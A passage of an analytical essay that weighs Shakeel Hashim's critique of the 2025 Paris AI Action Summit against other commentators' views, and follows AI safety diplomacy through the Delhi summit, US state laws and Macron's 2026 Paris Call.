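Hashim's claim about the earlier commitments, that Paris "ignored them entirely", is too strong, because the signatories noted them. He himself reported on 14 February, in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, that a "bunch of companies" had met their commitments before the summit.

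Campos and Touzet point out that the organisers gave the companies no place in the programme to report back on their frameworks, and the governments' thresholds had disappeared. In the same newsletter, Hashim noted that Mistral had still not published a framework. France was promoting a company that had missed the Seoul deadline. It's odd that he left this out of the opinion piece, where it would have linked his complaints about French industry and Seoul.

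### The forecasts

Hashim relied on Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for the claim that time is short. He had quoted both more fully in January, in Transformer's *Unravelling the Stargate spin*. Hassabis thought AGI was "probably like three to five years away". Amodei did not expect AI to take much longer than 2027 to become better than humans at almost everything. He said he still had some uncertainty, but that it was "greatly reduced".

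Hashim was somewhat less cautious in the opinion piece. He wrote that Amodei "predicted human-level AI by 2027" and added his outer limit of 2030. In the statement Anthropic published after the summit, Amodei wrote "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". Hashim concluded that, if leading developers are right, "we have perhaps two years" before the first AGI systems. That is near the early end of Amodei's range and shorter than anything Hassabis had said. Hashim also had doubts that week, remarking in the 14 February newsletter that Anthropic's revenue forecasts for 2027 did not seem "particularly consistent" with AGI by that year.

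Governments have good reason to prepare for AGI even if it is only fairly likely within five or ten years, which is close to what Hashim had told Filan. But his claim that the time for voluntary steps is over depends on the shorter estimate. A series of voluntary deadlines like the one at Seoul might gradually become rules over ten years, but probably not over two.

Hashim also quoted Hassabis telling Axios that he wished economists, philosophers and social scientists would spend more time on what kind of world people want. Hashim inserted the words "with AGI" into the quote, which fits the context. He then wrote that such conversations were "entirely absent" from the summit. That may be true of the leaders' sessions, but at the side events Knott heard the economist Joseph Stiglitz speak on AI and inequality, the physicist Max Tegmark argue against building AGI at all, and a BBC panel discuss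 who should pay to retrain workers.

### What should replace the declarations

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Hashim quotes him in support. They agree that governments were moving too slowly, but they want different things. Amodei's first demand was that democracies stay ahead in AI and control the supply of chips, with the growing security risks second. Hashim wants agreements between the US and China, which he calls "desperately needed", and faults France for not helping to negotiate them. In his 7 February newsletter, Hashim had already quoted Amodei as "relatively skeptical" about cooperation with China, and said he disagreed with much of the interview the quote came from.

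Hashim argues that countries need to cooperate because they face a "collective action" problem, in which each gains by pushing ahead with AI, though all of them might be safer if they all held back. He sees a "dark irony" in Paris, where the failure to cooperate showed why cooperation is necessary. But that failure is also evidence against his remedy, since governments that would not set aside their own industries' interests for a non-binding statement seem unlikely to accept binding limits. Hashim's only answer is that the summit might serve as a "wake-up call".

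He also never says whether the agreements he wants are treaties or something looser, what they would restrict, which countries would have to join or who would check compliance. Amodei was more specific, though less ambitious. He asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the most serious risks from the developers in their own countries, which they could do without waiting for China.

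Hashim came closer to a practical proposal in the 14 February newsletter, when he discussed Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He argued that governments should tackle catastrophic risks separately from bias and ethics, because Republicans would otherwise reject a whole package over one part they disliked. He traced the problem to 2023, when there was "overwhelming pressure" to include bias and ethics in AI safety. This suggests a different diagnosis from the opinion piece, where he mostly blamed French self-interest.

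## How others read Paris, and where they disagree with Hashim

Few people who wrote about the Paris summit denied that safety was less prominent there than at the earlier summits. They disagreed about whether that was bad and who was responsible.

### Those who agreed with Hashim

Zvi Mowshowitz, who worked partly from Hashim's leak, was much angrier than Hashim. Mowshowitz described the summit as "centrally coordination against AI Safety" and thought the statement did active harm. He also blamed the United States more than Hashim did, believing it had insisted on leaving out the serious risks, then refused to sign anyway because of the wording on diversity. The first claim is doubtful, because the leaked draft, dated ten days after President Trump took office, already left those risks out.

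Mowshowitz collected several posts, including one by the AI researcher Stephen Casper. Casper asked people to imagine that the 2015 Paris climate conference had been called the "Energy Action Summit", that oil companies had been invited, and that the agreement had said nothing about climate change.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford was calmer and more specific in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. He thinks summits are for governments to work out together where AI is heading, which companies can't do for them. He also thinks governments should press companies for clear danger thresholds, tests for when a model reaches one, and a plan for what happens then. "Paris didn't even take a single step in this direction," he wrote. Hashim treated the French fundraising as a symptom of failure, but Wildeford welcomed it. He would rather see data centres in France than in China or the UAE, and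 he wanted the United States to have a serious competitor that is also a democracy.

Max Tegmark, with his argument against building AGI at all, went further than any of them.

### The case for a wider summit

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, opened the summit by talking about sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces that she was glad to see "these core problems raised from the start". Most of the countries that signed the Paris statement have no frontier AI company to regulate, but AI can affect workers and power grids in all of them.

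The fullest defence of this approach is an analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership that promotes e-commerce in developing countries. Its author concedes most of Hashim's facts, including that France deliberately lowered its ambitions and that the countries merely "noted" the earlier safety commitments, which in diplomatic language falls "just short of ignoring" them. But the author thinks this was right, because the summit moved from "speculative long-term risks" to problems people already have, and calls the result "a triumph of clarity and purpose". The author also approves of the statement's call to avoid market concentration, and of its support for the UN when it was under heavy attack.

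That case is respectable on jobs and market power but thin on risk. The author calls the long-term dangers speculative without discussing the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts had just reviewed the evidence for those dangers.

### Critics of corporate power

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, and AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss one, were disappointed for a different reason. Kak and Myers West, who run AI Now and attended as delegates, supported the French plan for public-interest AI but feared that the "false urgency of the global AI arms race" would eclipse it. They thought companies and the governments courting them were setting the terms of that race in private. They also objected to the prominence of military AI on the agenda, though the countries left it out of the statement itself.

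In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp welcomed Current AI, the new public-private partnership, and were pleased that AI's environmental cost had become a subject of international politics. They were more critical of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France announced at the summit. It had no enforceable obligations, and AlgorithmWatch declined to join because it considered the coalition window-dressing. Like Amodei, they wrote of a missed opportunity, but they had wanted governments to reject the "bigger-is-better" thinking of the companies that build powerful AI, while he had wanted more urgency about the technology.

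These critics share Hashim's suspicion that the French government was too close to industry, but they would not have been much happier with the summit he had in mind. He wanted leaders to talk about AGI, and Kak and Myers West thought that talk of a race gave the companies their power.

### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice-president, rejected the premise of the first two summits. He told the leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He said AI would "never replace human beings" and promised American workers a "seat at the table" in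 federal decisions on AI.

Wildeford thought Vance was right about much of this, including overregulation in Europe, working with allies, and protecting American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". That last point shows that Vance accepted some of the security risks. Vance's suspicion of incumbents is sensible in general, but neither Wildeford nor Mowshowitz accepted that safety rules were a big-company project, because the big companies mostly lobby against them. Wildeford also pointed out that Vance gave no evidence for his claim about jobs, which is a weakness in a policy that promises to protect workers.

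### What the series was for

Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, a preview of the February 2026 Delhi summit, goes too far in calling safety "the sole focus of the first two summits". (The article gives the publication's view, not necessarily Hashim's.) The countries at Bletchley also called fairness, privacy and bias critically important, and the leaders at Seoul issued a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". Clifford had told MPs that later hosts would choose their own focus.

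France was therefore free to widen the agenda. Dropping the work already under way is harder to defend, since ministers at Seoul had aimed to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the French summit.

Hashim's side can appeal to the summits' original intent, but its better argument is that nobody else was doing this job. Transformer described the public-interest topics as "already well-served by efforts at the UN and elsewhere". Against that, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a collection of essays on the Delhi summit, defended development as a proper purpose for global cooperation on AI and objected to leaving it until after safety. Some people who work on safety partly agree. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that her field had done a poor job of bringing in the global south.

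### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

Mowshowitz attributed the US refusal to sign to the statement's language on diversity, and the eTrade for all analysis attributed it to the emphasis on the public good and a stronger UN. A year later in Delhi, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," which fits the second explanation. Nobody seems to think the US refused because the statement was weak on safety.

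Britain's reasons are less clear. A Downing Street spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Hashim accepted this explanation, and Wildeford found it apt. It describes the statement accurately, and it fits the government's decision that week to put "security" in the name of its AI Safety Institute. According to a post by Hashim, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was also promising to make companies hand over their models for testing.

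Others doubted it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Britain had fallen back on "not doing anything that might annoy the Americans", and Connor Axiotes, another commentator who wanted more on safety, didn't think either country had refused for the sake of safety. Both posts are in Mowshowitz's collection. The eTrade for all author was more inclined to believe the British, and read the prime minister's absence from Paris as a sign that he disliked the new direction.

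Britain's later conduct gives some evidence for each side. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), all the G7 countries endorsed the Delhi declaration. That declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and doesn't obviously address Britain's complaints about Paris. The United States signed it too, which favours the doubters. But Britain also signed the Paris Call, a declaration on frontier AI that Macron organised in November 2026, according to the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States did not sign that declaration, but by then Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, so this evidence is also inconclusive.

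Both motives were probably at work in February 2025, since a government that found the text empty had little to gain by signing it and annoying Washington.

### Voluntary promises and state laws

Hashim wanted an end to non-binding commitments, but Wildeford was not ready to give up on them. Wildeford wrote that by the time of the Paris summit, every top company investing billions in AI had made some voluntary safety commitment, and he gave the summits much of the credit. He also acknowledged that hardly anyone seemed to care that Mistral had no framework, so the pledges only work on companies that outsiders are willing to shame.

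Mowshowitz listed four conditions for relying on voluntary commitments. There must be few enough companies to hold responsible, the companies must be willing to cooperate, outsiders must be able to see what they are doing, and governments must be ready to step in if a company breaks its word. He thought at most the first condition held in early 2025.

The AI Now Institute (2026) was more hostile. In an essay published before the Delhi summit, it warned that voluntary regimes can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It added that such pledges cover a narrow band of future risks and have much less to do with labour, competition or children's safety. So AI Now agreed with Hashim that governments needed enforceable rules, but wanted them to cover a different set of harms.

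American states have since supplied some of what Mowshowitz found missing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

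These laws support Hashim's view that promises were not enough. But their central duty is one that companies had already accepted at Seoul, and California made it law about sixteen months later. Most of the big developers had a framework by then, which presumably made it easier for legislators to demand one. If so, the voluntary stage was worth having. It also led to binding rules faster than Hashim seems to have thought possible, though they are state laws and he had asked for international agreements.

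Congress may go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three federal bills that would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None of the bills has passed. They called it "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" that none of the three overrides stronger state laws.

### The two-year forecast

Hashim said the world had "perhaps two years" before the first AGI systems, a period that ends in February 2027. As of early December 2026, the best public models still fall short of AGI.

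The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

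AI is doing mathematics that human experts had failed to do for decades. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof in October 2026 about pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", was still open late that month.

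So the two-year figure will probably prove somewhat early, but not by enough to justify the Paris agenda. Governments that expected AGI in 2029 would still have had good reason to discuss it in 2025. These results also make it harder to call the urgency false, at least about the technology. Kak and Myers West were mainly talking about a race between countries, though, and they may still be right that talk of a race helps the companies.

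The developers' own forecasts have not moved much closer. Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the Delhi summit that early forms of superintelligence were "only a couple of years away", and that Hassabis said AGI could arrive within five years. Perrigo described this as half of Hassabis's earlier estimate. But Hassabis's forecast had barely changed, since Transformer had quoted him in January 2025 as saying three to five years.

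By November 2026 Hashim was arguing with a different group, people in AI safety who had given up on policy altogether. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this defeatist and premature. They also reported growing fear that companies were close to AI that can train a more powerful successor on its own, perhaps as soon as the following summer.

### Delhi

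Transformer expected little from the Delhi summit. The Indian organisers had seven working groups, called "chakras", and safety was one topic among many. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, said that frontier safety was still under discussion but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He added that over the last two years "the worst has not come true".

The article contains the practical proposal that Hashim's piece on Paris lacked. Lucia Velasco of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative wants to split the summits into two tracks. A core group of leading AI countries and companies would handle the safety of advanced AI, and a wider group would discuss how the technology can serve the public. She argues that an AI superpower has no incentive to discuss its national security with countries that don't build advanced AI. The obvious drawback is that most of the world would have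 no say over risks it shares, which is close to the flaw Iliadis described.

Another expert, whom Transformer did not name, cared mainly that the series continue. If something terrible happens in 2029, he said, governments will be grateful to have a forum ready. Transformer called this "a depressingly low bar", but it's a reasonable argument for anyone who thinks governments will act only after a disaster.

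The summit went much as Transformer had predicted. Perrigo found that it was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. The companies' new "frontier AI commitments" covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving its performance in under-represented languages, but did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

The United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, along with 91 other countries and organisations. The Brookings writers took this as a possible sign that Washington is open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary. The endorsement is weaker evidence about safety, because the text the Americans came back to committed them to very little. On the whole, Delhi supports the view that Paris was a lasting retreat, since a second host in a row gave frontier risk a minor place. But the series survived, with Bengio presenting a new edition of the expert report in Delhi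 and Switzerland due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The Paris Call

Macron provided the best evidence that the retreat was not permanent. On 9 November 2026, 21 months after his summit, he gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and warned that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". Their declaration covers most of what Hashim found lacking in the Paris statement. The signatories name cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork. They plan a common framework for testing frontier models, and developers promise to be able to shut their models down, including during training. Mistral signed, although it still had no safety framework in July.

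Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, though the US treasury secretary took part. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the original six and describes the text as open to new endorsements, which probably explains the difference.

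CeSIA, a French AI safety group, reasonably complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The signatories set no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and the developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the copy on the French presidency's website, lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, but nobody commits to verifying anything by a particular date. The Paris Call is also a poor substitute for Velasco's core group, because neither of the two leading AI powers signed it.

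It does weaken the claim that Paris was a lasting retreat, at least for France. Wildeford predicted something like this in 2025, when he wrote that the mood about AI had changed every year and would change again. Britain is moving the same way. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records Burnham thanking Macron for his work on international cooperation. Three weeks later, Burnham announced that human control of AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), he is proposing a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain would have to put the compact to the United States and China, which both belong to the G20 and whose signatures Macron did not get.
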